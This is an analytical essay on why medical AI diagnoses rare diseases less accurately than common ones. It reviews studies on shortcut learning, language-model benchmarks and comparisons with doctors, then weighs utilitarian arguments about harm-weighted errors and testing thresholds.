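Suppose 10,000 patients have identical findings in all the data a model receives. Of these, 9,800 have a common disease and 200, or 2%, have a rare one. A model that always predicts the common disease is right for 98% of the patients and wrong for everyone with the rare disease. More training on the same findings cannot change this, because it would only refine the model's estimate that 2% of these patients have the rare disease.

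Naming the rare disease at random does not help much either. If the model named it for a random 2% of these patients, it would catch about four of the 200 who have it and misdiagnose about 196 people with the common disease.

Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the available information determines the answer less reliably for one group than for another, no model can equalise their error rates unless it gets more information or does worse than the best possible model. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for simple linear models with imprecise measurements, where neither more training data nor a separate model for each group removes the difference.

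The model may still hold useful information, since one trained with a smoother penalty could report the 2% chance of the rare disease. Reporting that probability does not improve average accuracy, and "I don't know" counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues show that under right-or-wrong grading, a best guess always scores at least as well as declining to answer, and here the best guess is the common disease. Whether a 2% chance justifies another test depends on the stakes, which accuracy does not measure.

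### Failures inside a single label

Developers cannot check a rare group separately if their labels do not distinguish it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that one label covers several kinds of case, and the model does badly on some of them without anyone noticing.

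Their best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A radiologist looked through the cases that a chest X-ray model had missed and noticed that many had no drain. The researchers then scored the model separately on cases with and without drains. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with drains and 0.77 on those without.

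The model had apparently learned to detect the drain used to treat a pneumothorax. This worked well on average because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. But patients who already have a drain are in much less danger than untreated patients, who can die from the condition.

Results in the same paper suggest that rarity is not the only cause. A model for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, though it found 95.7% of an even rarer type. In a set of limb X-rays, the model did better on images with metal implants (11% of abnormal cases) than on the whole set, but much worse on worn joints (43%). Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, unlike wear. The training labels also marked only about 60% of the worn joints as abnormal, and the ideal case does not account for errors caused by wrong labels.

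Researchers still struggle with the chest-drain problem. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), large pretrained models did no better than chance on small pneumothoraces without a drain when the researchers trained only a simple final layer. Results improved when they retrained the models more fully, which suggests the images held information the simple layer could not use. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tests another remedy for the same shortcut.

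Checking more groups helps only if someone has recorded the right ones. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups a model fails often do not match the information developers have about patients, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures come from properties of the image signal that are not in any clinical record. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a program to sort the cases into clusters. It separated most of the drain cases from the others but found nothing useful in the limb X-rays.

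Even a separate score for each group can mislead. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, note that two groups can have similar ranking scores while a single diagnostic cut-off leads to overdiagnosis in one and underdiagnosis in the other.

### What data, tests and larger models can fix

| Cause of failure | Larger model | More rare cases | New test |
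|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Yes | Not by itself | Only if it makes the distinction simpler |
| Too few examples | No, and it may do harm | Yes | Sometimes, if doctors already know what the result means |
| Findings shared with a common disease | No | No | Yes, if it separates the diseases well enough |

A larger model can do harm when there are few examples, because a more flexible model more easily fits chance patterns in a small sample, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain.

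A new test has to be very good to change the most probable answer. Suppose that, among the same 10,000 patients with identical findings, a test is positive in 95% of those with the rare disease and 5% of those with the common one. It would flag 190 patients with the rare disease and 490 with the common one, so the common disease would still be the best guess for everyone who tested positive. If only 1% of the patients with the common disease tested positive, the test would flag 98 of them, and the best guess for a positive result would switch to the rare disease. The model would gain 190 correct answers and lose 98, raising its accuracy for these patients from 98% to 98.9%.

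Models A and B each do better on one kind of case, common or rare, but a larger model or one trained on more rare cases might beat both. If patients with rare conditions look exactly like those with common ones, however, any model will be wrong about some patients until doctors find a way to tell the two groups apart.

It isn't clear which of these problems affected the young woman whose lungs failed after she took Bactrim. If the warning system had access to her prescription, it probably had too few similar cases to learn what the drug could do. If it had no access, her data may have looked like many other patients' data, and more cases would not have helped until someone connected the system to the pharmacy records.

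## How well do current systems diagnose rare conditions?

Results from 2025 and 2026 studies differ but are compatible, because the researchers compared different things. In one study, small language models named the right disease for fewer than one in twenty patients with the rarest conditions. In others, AI helped find diagnoses that specialists had missed for years.

Some studies compare a system's accuracy for patients with rare conditions to its accuracy for other patients. Others compare the system with the care that patients with rare conditions would otherwise get. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 90% of patients with common conditions and 20% of patients with a rare one, while doctors working without it correctly diagnose 90% and 10%. The system is far less accurate for patients with the rare condition, but it doubles their chance of a correct diagnosis. People who care about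 equal treatment may object to the 70-point gap, but a patient with the rare condition still has good reason to want the system.

### Accuracy falls with prevalence

The most detailed comparison between patients comes from Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They sampled 2,000 of 10,374 patient records, each listing a patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the confirmed diagnosis. They gave language models the findings and asked for five possible diseases, ranked by likelihood. They then split the results into ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 10 people in a million, and less-rare diseases, which affect more. They analysed diseases of unknown prevalence separately.

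Of the eight models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, seven put the right disease first for 33% to 41% of patients with less-rare diseases. The eighth, Yi-1.5-9B, did so for only 7%. For ultra-rare diseases, none of the eight exceeded 4.6%. Medical training helped little, since the best of five specialised models reached 7.6%.

| System | Right first answer, less-rare diseases | Right first answer, ultra-rare diseases |
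|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (small) | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (small) | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Profile-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

Larger models narrow the gap but don't close it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger Chinese model, correctly diagnosed 18.6% of ultra-rare cases, and 22.4% when it reasoned before answering. The second figure is slightly inflated because, with reasoning on, the model returned usable answers for only 849 of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and the missing cases were harder. On the same 849 patients, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, so the size of the gap for those models is unknown.

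Accuracy falls steeply with rarity even within the ultra-rare group. One of the Qwen models correctly diagnosed 18.2% of patients whose disease affects between one and nine people in a million, and 0.4% of those whose disease is rarer still.

Jiang and colleagues did not include ordinary illnesses like pneumonia. Nearly everything in their collection is rare by everyday standards, so the gap they measured is between rare and extremely rare diseases. A few well-known diseases also make up much of the less-rare group. In the full collection, neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic condition that causes tumours along the nerves, accounts for 405 of the 1,167 less-rare cases, and the top five diseases account for about 60%.

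Because of this concentration, averaging over patients makes the models look better than they are on most less-rare diseases. When Jiang and colleagues gave equal weight to each disease instead of each patient, the small models' typical score on less-rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%. Their scores on ultra-rare diseases barely changed, so the gap between the two groups shrank from a factor of between 9 and 25 to one of between 2 and 6.

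### Rarity and exposure

Language models learn from text, and less is usually written about rare diseases. Jiang and colleagues therefore do not claim that low prevalence itself causes the errors. They cite a rival benchmark, RareArena, which found no drop in accuracy for rarer diseases and traced differences in accuracy to how often medical papers mention a disease. However, RareArena takes its cases from published reports, so it can include a very rare disease only if somebody has already written about it.

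Nobody outside the companies can count how often each disease appears in a model's training data. Jiang and colleagues instead used the number of cases of each disease in their own collection, assuming that much-studied diseases have more. Among diseases with equal numbers of cases, about 95% of the gap remained. A second check, which paired each less-rare disease with an ultra-rare one of similar frequency, gave a similar result but included only 13 pairs. Case counts are a crude measure of exposure in training, and the researchers say their checks limit how much of the gap exposure could explain but don't rule out an effect.

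If models fail because their training data contains too little about a disease, developers could help patients by adding better descriptions of it, without waiting for more cases.

Some evidence suggests that descriptions would be enough for many patients. Jiang and colleagues also built a simple program that compares a patient's findings with reference profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to unusual findings. It ranked the right disease first for 25.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases and 31.4% of those with less-rare ones. The findings of many patients with ultra-rare diseases therefore distinguished their disease from more common ones, but the small models failed to use those findings.

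This program may have had an unfair advantage. One curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records, and the same curator wrote many of the reference profiles. The program's 25.6% score already excludes any finding that appears in a profile only because of the patient's own case report. The score falls to 5.2% under a stricter rule that drops every finding the patient's report supports. Jiang and colleagues consider that rule too harsh because it also drops findings that other reports have established. The language models may also have had an advantage, since their training text probably included many of the same case reports.

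### Answering only the easier cases

A system that is usually wrong could still be useful if it answered only when it was likely to be right and left the other patients to doctors. Jiang and colleagues use a simple piece of arithmetic to check whether this is possible. Let $p$ be the share of all cases in which the system's first answer is right, and $c$ the share of cases it answers. Then

$$\text{accuracy on answered cases} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

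If a model correctly diagnoses 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare conditions, it is right about 46 of every 1,000. If it answers only 100 of those 1,000 cases, its accuracy on them is at most 46%, which it reaches only if all 46 correct diagnoses are among them. A better measure of confidence can help pick out the correct diagnoses but can't add to them. To be right about half of the patients it answers while answering one in ten, a model must be right about at least 5% of all patients.

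None of the eight small models meets that condition for ultra-rare diseases. Their ceilings run from 7% to 46%, and their actual results were much lower. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence hardly distinguished one patient from another. Its most confident answers covered 92% of ultra-rare patients, and about 5% of those answers were right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro easily meets the condition because 18.6% is more than the 10% of cases it would answer. Its ceiling is therefore 100%, though this does not guarantee high accuracy.

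The test is also easier to pass if a doctor reads all five diseases on the list instead of only the first. Four of the eight small models then pass. This helps a patient only if her doctor has the time and means to check five unusual diseases.

The ceiling has to be calculated separately for rare-case patients. If a clinic with 900 less-rare patients and 100 ultra-rare ones used a model with Llama's success rates, the model would diagnose about 358 of them correctly. It could therefore answer only 100 patients and be right about every one. Those 100 might include no ultra-rare patients, and a clinic that looked only at overall accuracy on answered cases would not notice.

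The profile-matching program was much better at selecting which cases to answer. Jiang and colleagues measured how far its top candidate scored above the runner-up, and accepted its answers only for the 10% of patients with ultra-rare conditions for whom this margin was widest. Between 74% and 81% of those answers were right, though the figure drops to about 12% under the strictest control for overlapping records. Even at the higher rates, around one confident answer in four or five is wrong and may send a patient and her relatives for needless tests. The selection also depends on how much doctors have written down. None of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, as someone might have at a first appointment, received a confident answer, although the program's top candidate was right for about 19% of them, not far below the 24% for patients with eight to eleven findings.

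*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews patients and decides whether to answer or defer. A language model handles the conversation, and a separate program calculates the probability of each disease. The program starts from how common each disease is, updates the probabilities after every reply and picks the most informative next question. It gives a diagnosis only when the probability of one disease passes a threshold that the clinic can set. In tests with simulated patients, the system did better than leading language models that ran the whole interview alone.

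A single probability threshold for diagnosis is harder to reach for rare diseases than for common ones. If the threshold is 90%, a disease that starts at a probability of one in ten needs evidence that is 81 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. A disease that starts at one in 1,000 needs evidence about 9,000 times as likely. Patients with rare conditions will therefore leave without a diagnosis more often, which is safer than a confident mistake but means they benefit less from the system. Kesmen and colleagues' main data set contains invented patients and covers 49 diseases, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of rare diseases it leaves out.

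### How doctors do without AI

Comparing AI with existing care requires knowing how well doctors do, and the answer depends heavily on which patients the researchers choose.

*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open language models on patients whose doctors had already recorded a rare disease. To find these patients, the researchers used a language model to search the notes of 1,000 patients from a large set of hospital records, and four medical students checked the results. This left 145 patients with an average of about 128 findings each, far more than in the tidy published cases that most benchmarks use. The five models were given these findings and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3, put the recorded disease first 20.3% of the time and in its top ten 40.1% of the time. The weakest, Mixtral, scored 6.8% and 22.6%.

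The models tended to succeed when a patient had the well-documented signs of the disease. They did worse when the illness was both rare and atypical. But Eiz AlDin and colleagues tested no patients with common diseases and no doctors, so their results cannot show how the models' accuracy on rare diseases compares with their accuracy on common ones, or with that of doctors. The patients' own doctors would have scored perfectly by construction, because the correct answers came from their notes. Those doctors had also seen the patients and ordered tests, whereas the models had only a list of findings, many of which were probably unrelated to the rare disease.

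Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten diagnostic odyssey for patients with rare diseases* (2025) describes 90 patients at the other extreme, whom many doctors had already failed to diagnose. They came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people with unexplained illnesses. Half of them had their first symptoms before they were eight months old. The median time from first symptoms to diagnosis was 7.6 years, so a typical patient fell ill as a baby and got a diagnosis at about age eight.

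That figure is not a fair estimate for rare diseases in general. The network takes the hardest cases, which makes the wait look longer, but the figure also leaves out anyone still waiting, because all 90 patients had a diagnosis by 2024. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) says that roughly half of people with rare diseases remain undiagnosed after extensive testing and specialist review.

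OpenAI also describes a patient named Kyra. When she was nine, her mother noticed that she could no longer get as low in her karate stances. Her paediatrician could not explain the weakness and sent her to a specialist. By 13 she used a wheelchair and depended on a ventilator. About a week before her 28th birthday, she learned that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, in which abnormal proteins build up in the muscles. The disease has no cure, but in ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026), she says that "at the very least it's nice to have a name".

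### AI against the care patients would otherwise get

The Vanderbilt researchers gave two language models the clinical summaries that the network uses at intake and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. GPT-4o found the right one for 12 of the 90 patients (13.3%) and Llama 3.1 8B for nine (10.0%). The original clinical review had found it for five (5.6%).

Llama 3.1 8B is the same small model that did badly in Jiang and colleagues' study, where it correctly diagnosed 39.2% of less-rare patients and only 4.6% of ultra-rare ones. Its performance on rare conditions looks poor compared with its performance on other patients, but respectable compared with doctors' first suggestions for some of the hardest patients in America. The percentages from the two studies are not comparable, because the studies used different patients, kinds of input and scoring.

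These favorable results are tentative. Llama beat the clinical review by only four patients, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4o beat it by only seven. The reviewers also worked with the medical knowledge of their day, while the models may have learned from later research. Vanderbilt University Medical Center notes that studies following new patients are still necessary. Doctors eventually diagnosed all 90 patients, so the models would probably help by suggesting diagnoses earlier, and doctors would still have to confirm them.

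In a larger study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used the o3 Deep Research model to re-examine 376 unsolved cases that specialists had given up on or set aside. For each case, the model received the patient's findings and a table of genetic variants, usually from the child and both parents. It had to propose a genetic cause and explain its reasoning. Experts reviewed the proposals, and a proposal counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory confirmed it.

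The work led to 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases: 10 of 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, four of 61 cases of neuromuscular disease, two of 15 cases of early psychosis and two of 200 cases of sudden unexpected death in children. In one psychosis case, the model suggested that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, based on a run of poor-quality readings there. Nobody had listed the missing piece in the data, but further sequencing confirmed it.

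Somebody elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but they were missing from the team's records. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, about 3% of the cases. Press coverage can make the results look better than they were. ABC News, for example, wrote as if the researchers had reviewed only the 18 patients who got an answer. The model did much better on cases with known answers, finding the correct gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 patients in one set. However, the team had used those cases to refine the model's instructions, and solved cases are likely to be easier.

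The study had no comparison group of experts who re-examined the same cases without AI. OpenAI reports that similar reviews of heavily studied cases also produce gains below 10%, so specialists might have found some of the 18 diagnoses anyway. But specialists rarely have time to re-examine old cases. The model needed about six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News, and for many of these families the realistic alternative was that nobody would reopen the case. The researchers did not measure how much time experts spent on false leads, the main drawback to weigh against the diagnoses.

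Microsoft's results are more striking. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in steps, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. A coordinating program runs a simulated panel of experts that questions the patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in. The study, published in *Science* in October 2026, used more than 300 unusual and confusing cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system diagnosed about 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials.

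This is strong evidence that AI can beat a generalist on a difficult case. It is weaker evidence that patients with rare conditions would be better off than they are now, because a hospital would normally send them to a specialist or a team. The cases were also simulations based on published ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so somebody had already solved each of them, and the file contained the clues. Patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network have no such guarantee, which is probably one reason success rates there are so much lower.

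Microsoft also tested the system on more typical emergency cases, where it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The similar scores of 83% and 80% don't show that the system serves unusual patients as well as ordinary ones, because the two sets of cases came from different places and a difficult case may involve a common disease with a misleading presentation. To check for a gap between patients with rare and common diseases, researchers would need to sort the cases by prevalence, as Jiang and colleagues did, and give the system equally good information about each patient.

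In all of these studies, someone had already decided that the patient needed a diagnosis and asked the system for one. The young woman whose lungs failed after she took Bactrim depended on a different kind of AI, which was supposed to raise an alarm without being asked. For a patient like her, whether the AI improves on existing care depends on whether staff stay as watchful with a warning system as they would without one, which a test of diagnostic accuracy cannot measure.

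## Would a utilitarian maximise average accuracy?

Current systems often do worse for patients with the rarest diseases, but that alone does not make it wrong to use them. Azhir and colleagues trace the problem to the utilitarian goal of machine learning. A utilitarian could reply that we treat patients as equals by pursuing this goal.

Suppose for now that every error by the two imaginary models does the same harm. Model A makes 99 fewer errors than model B on common cases and 50 more on rare ones, so a hospital that installs B lets 99 people come to harm in order to spare 50 others. Those 99 are harder to picture than the unusual patient whom model A fails, but they are just as real. Since the 50 had no more to lose, the only reason to put them first is that their condition is unusual, which seems a poor reason. For the 50 to outweigh the 99, each patient with a common condition would have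 to count for about half as much as each patient with the rare one.

### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave this line of thought its best-known defence. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he imagines someone who prefers capitalism to socialism because capitalism has made him a millionaire. Nobody would call this a moral judgement, but Harsanyi argues that it would become one if the man chose as though he had an equal chance of ending up in each position in society. A rational chooser would then pick the society with the highest expected utility. With equal chances, expected utility is the mean utility of all the positions, which average utilitarians want to maximise.

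Someone about to become one of the hospital's 10,000 patients, with an equal chance of being each of them, would have a 5.75% chance of a wrong answer with model A and a 6.24% chance with model B. If all errors are equally bad, she should want A. The 5.75% already accounts for the possibility that she will have the rare condition.

The philosopher John Rawls used a very similar thought experiment but concluded that people would choose the society in which the worst-off person fares best. Harsanyi considered this way of choosing highly irrational.

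Averaging utilities requires comparing one person's gains with another's, which many economists thought impossible. Harsanyi replies that people do it all the time, by imagining themselves in somebody else's place with that person's tastes and background. He admits that they often do it badly, but a parent with one nut left at the end of a trip still has to decide which member of the family needs it most, despite any philosophical doubts about the comparison. A hospital choosing between two models is in much the same position.

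### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, first published in 1955, does without the imaginary chooser. It concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. It makes three assumptions:

1. Each person's own preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The moral preferences of whoever is judging satisfy them too.
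3. If at least one person prefers X to Y, and nobody prefers Y to X, the judge prefers X.

Independence is the most disputed of the axioms. It requires that someone who prefers X to Y also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, outcomes can be assigned numbers, called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

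Doctors can measure these numbers with the standard gamble, a method described in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024). A patient chooses between living some years in poor health for certain and a gamble that gives her the same number of years in normal health with probability $p$ and otherwise kills her. If she finds the two options equally good when $p$ is 0.8, her utility for poor health is 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1.

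From the three assumptions it follows that the judge must rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i U_i, \qquad a_i > 0$$

A fourth assumption, that the judge treats everybody alike, makes the weights equal.

None of the assumptions involves adding up people's utilities, but together they imply a weighted sum. The rough argument starts from the third assumption, which makes the judge's ranking depend only on how the options affect each person's utility. If a coin toss decides between two options, everyone's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two options, and by the second assumption so is the judge's. If the judge's utility is always halfway when everyone else's is, it must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the third assumption still leave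 the judge's utility close to a weighted sum of everyone else's.

### What the theorem adds up

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) set out Sen and Weymark's two main objections in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. Sen argued that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people choose under risk, and that nothing shows they also measure how well people's lives go. Weymark argued that other numbers would represent the same preferences equally well, and that with those numbers the formula would no longer be a plain sum.

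Suppose that well-being runs from 0 to 100, and that people are cautious, so that their utility is the square root of their well-being. Rising from 0 to 25 then adds five units of utility, and so does rising from 25 to 100. A judge who adds up utilities will treat the two gains as equal, although the first is only a third as large in well-being. This judge is applying the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, rather than utilitarianism about well-being. The priority view would give more weight to helping patients whom a missed diagnosis leaves very badly off.

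Harsanyi answers that the risks people take show how much they care about something. If a person risked his life escaping from a despotic government to get a university education, the education must matter a great deal to him. This is partly persuasive, but two patients who value their sight equally might still disagree about whether to risk a dangerous eye operation.

Fleurbaey and Mongin give a more formal reply. They suppose that a traditional utilitarian, who adds up well-being when outcomes are certain, can extend her ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that her measure of well-being must then be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility after all. Anyone else who satisfies the conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same quantities, possibly with unequal weights. A critic can still refuse to extend the utilitarian's ranking to lotteries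 in this way.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves takes the dispute to be about words. If someone asks for a cube "twice as big", ordinary English does not settle whether its edges, its faces or its volume should double. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly vague before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise. That may clear him of a mistake, but the choice of scale still matters to a hospital because it affects how many minor errors are as bad as one grave one.

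### Fair chances

Peter Diamond attacked the second assumption in 1967. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, retell his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two people with an equal claim to it. The government could give the good to the first person or toss a coin. These policies are equally good by the independence axiom, since one person gets it either way. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a chance. Epstein and Segal quote a judge who took this view in the trial of Holmes, a seaman who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841. The judge thought the victims should have been picked by lot.

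Harsanyi replied that someone who acts for others must follow "higher standards of rationality" than in private life. According to *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), Sen denied that these higher standards had to include the independence axiom. The same paper objects that Harsanyi's assumption prevents a society from being more cautious about risk than its members.

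Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people would want to reshuffle everyone's genes at random for the sake of fairness. And if a coin toss is fair, why not toss again once somebody has lost, and keep tossing for ever? Epstein and Segal answer that a person who has lost a fair toss has had her chance. Their formula for social welfare values fair chances without calling for endless tosses, but they leave open when to start counting chances.

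Whether model A is fair to a patient with a rare condition depends on when we start counting her chances. If we count from before her birth, she may have had the same chance as everyone else of avoiding the condition, in which case A is fair to her. If we count from the day she reaches the hospital, A gives her an 80% chance of a wrong answer, compared with 5% for most other patients. The options in Diamond's example also have equal total benefit, so the example does not show how much total benefit a hospital should give up to make chances fairer.

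### Counting harm instead of errors

The utilitarian case for A has so far assumed that all errors are equally harmful. Harsanyi's theorems are about utility, and nothing in them supports that assumption. Let an error on a common case do one unit of harm, and let an error on a rare case do $r$ units. The total harms are

$$H_A = 495 + 80r, \qquad H_B = 594 + 30r$$

Model B does less harm when $50r$ exceeds 99, which happens when $r$ is above 1.98.

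| Harm of a rare-case error ($r$) | Total harm with A | Total harm with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 575 | 624 |
| 1.98 | 653.4 | 653.4 |
| 10 | 1,295 | 894 |

So if missing the rare condition is even twice as bad as a common error, a utilitarian should choose B, the less accurate model. At $r = 10$, A does about 45% more harm than B.

The break-even ratio rises quickly as the condition gets rarer. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who have it, $\Delta_c$ is A's lead in accuracy on common cases (here 0.01) and $\Delta_r$ is B's lead on rare ones (here 0.5), the ratio is

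$$r^* = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta_c}{\pi\,\Delta_r}$$

With the same leads, it is about 20 for a condition that affects one patient in 1,000 and about 200 for one that affects one in 10,000.

The right value of $r$ is also lower than it may look, because it should include only harm that a correct answer would have prevented. For an incurable condition like Kyra's muscle disease, an earlier diagnosis may end years of uncertainty but cannot restore the patient's strength. An error that a doctor is sure to notice also does little harm.

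Some researchers have begun to score medical AI by harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested models on requests for clinical advice and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of these errors were omissions, in which a model failed to recommend something the patient needed. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests AI advice on matching cancer drugs to tumours, gives its largest weight, 0.30, to the mistake of approving a therapy that the evidence does not support. Such weights are judgements about clinical risk, and other experts could reasonably choose different ones, but equal weights are harder to defend.

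### When to test for an unlikely disease

The same reasoning gives a rule for deciding when to test. Suppose a patient has probability $p$ of having a serious disease. Let $H$ be the harm of missing it and $c$ the harm of a needless test, including anxiety, side effects and expense. If the doctor doesn't test, the expected harm is $pH$. If she does, and the test is reliable, the expected harm is $(1-p)c$, because only patients without the disease have a needless test. She should therefore test when $pH > (1-p)c$, or

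$$p > \frac{c}{H+c}$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless test, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

In the earlier example, 2% of the 10,000 patients with identical findings have a rare disease. Testing nobody would miss 200 cases, which does as much harm as 20,000 needless tests. Testing everyone would mean only 9,800 needless tests, so a utilitarian would test them all. The case for testing is weaker if the test is unreliable. For a test that finds only half of those with the disease, the probability of disease needed to justify testing rises to about 2%, which makes the decision very close.

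Accuracy gives the right decision only if $H$ equals $c$, when the threshold is one half. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and warns that accuracy may not reward correct probabilities unless the decision threshold is 0.5 or equal to the prevalence. Decision curve analysis, an alternative that *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) examines, uses the threshold to weigh misses against false alarms. With a threshold of 1%, one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms.

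Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two such rules in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues derive a treatment threshold of the same form as $c/(H+c)$, but note that doctors have not used the model widely because its thresholds often look implausible beside the ones they act on. They suggest this mismatch arises partly because patients value outcomes differently. In their version, a patient who minds the side effects of treatment twice as much as the equivalent harm from the disease has twice the threshold of one who minds both equally.

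These rules belong to medical decision analysis, whose pioneers in the 1950s began to separate the probability of an outcome from its utility, meaning how good or bad it would be. Yu and colleagues argue that developers of medical AI need to return to this distinction. They describe a 14-year-old boy, short but healthy, whose parents are considering growth hormone. His doctor may doubt that gaining two centimetres is worth two years of daily injections, while the boy may think it is. They can agree about the probabilities and still disagree about what to do. When the researchers told GPT-4 to take the part of the doctor, the insurer or the parents, its answer changed to fit the role.

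The distinction also narrows the utilitarian's objection to machine learning. If a model already outputs the 2% chance of the rare disease, the hospital can set its threshold at 1% without retraining the model. The utilitarian would then object to the threshold that turned 2% into "no", and to the training only if the 2% was wrong.

### Discovery, trust and false alarms

A utilitarian also has to count effects on people other than the patient. What doctors learn from an unusual case can help many others, as happened with the EGFR mutation in lung cancer. For this reason Azhir and colleagues propose giving extra weight in training to cases with "discovery value". But recognising a known rare disease adds little to knowledge, and a model might add more by flagging patients who fit no familiar pattern.

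Loss of trust is another reason a utilitarian might not maximise average accuracy. Yu and colleagues warn that clinicians and patients may lose confidence in AI tools whose recommendations do not fit their values. Almost anyone could turn out to have a rare disease, so a hospital known to give up on unusual patients might worry its other patients too. This prediction about behaviour is plausible but needs evidence.

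Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian. He judged acts by general rules, and the rules by how well society would do if everyone followed them. He thought people are better off with a network of rights and obligations that nobody may break for mere expediency, except in extreme emergencies. A doctor's duty to put her own patient first could well be one of these obligations. It is less clear that the best rule for developers would require them to give the same priority to every rare disease.

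The indirect effects can also count against rare-case patients. Building and checking a model for thousands of rare diseases takes money and expert time that could help other people. False alarms also do harm. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and an alarm catches 90% of cases but goes off wrongly for 1% of everyone else. Among a million patients, it would find 90 of the 100 who have the disease and raise 9,999 false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm does slightly more harm than good, even without counting the harm from staff learning to ignore it.

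In the case of the young woman who took Bactrim, whether to look for a drug reaction depends on timing. Her reaction is so rare that testing every young user of the drug would be worthwhile only if missing a case were thousands of times as bad as a needless test. Once her lungs are failing and her cultures grow no bacteria, a drug reaction is far more likely. Checking her recent prescriptions takes almost no effort, so a utilitarian would want the system to suggest doing so.

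### Where the disagreement starts

A utilitarian can therefore accept much of the case against average accuracy. She should object when a hospital ignores how serious errors are, treats a 2% chance of a deadly disease as zero, or never checks how much harm its system does to patients with rare conditions. She can also accept most of the extra weights Azhir and colleagues propose, which reflect the risk of death, the value of discovery, and fairness to underserved groups.

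But a utilitarian will not give patients extra weight just because their condition is rare. Another formula from Azhir and colleagues adds the mean loss among common-case patients to $\lambda$ times the mean loss among rare-case patients. If 1% of patients have the rare condition, setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes each of them count as much as 99 common-case patients. To minimise total harm when $r$ is 10, $\lambda$ should be about 0.1 for this condition and about 0.001 for one that affects one patient in 10,000. Azhir and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who sets $\lambda$ near zero, and a utilitarian can meet it by pointing out how few patients have the condition.

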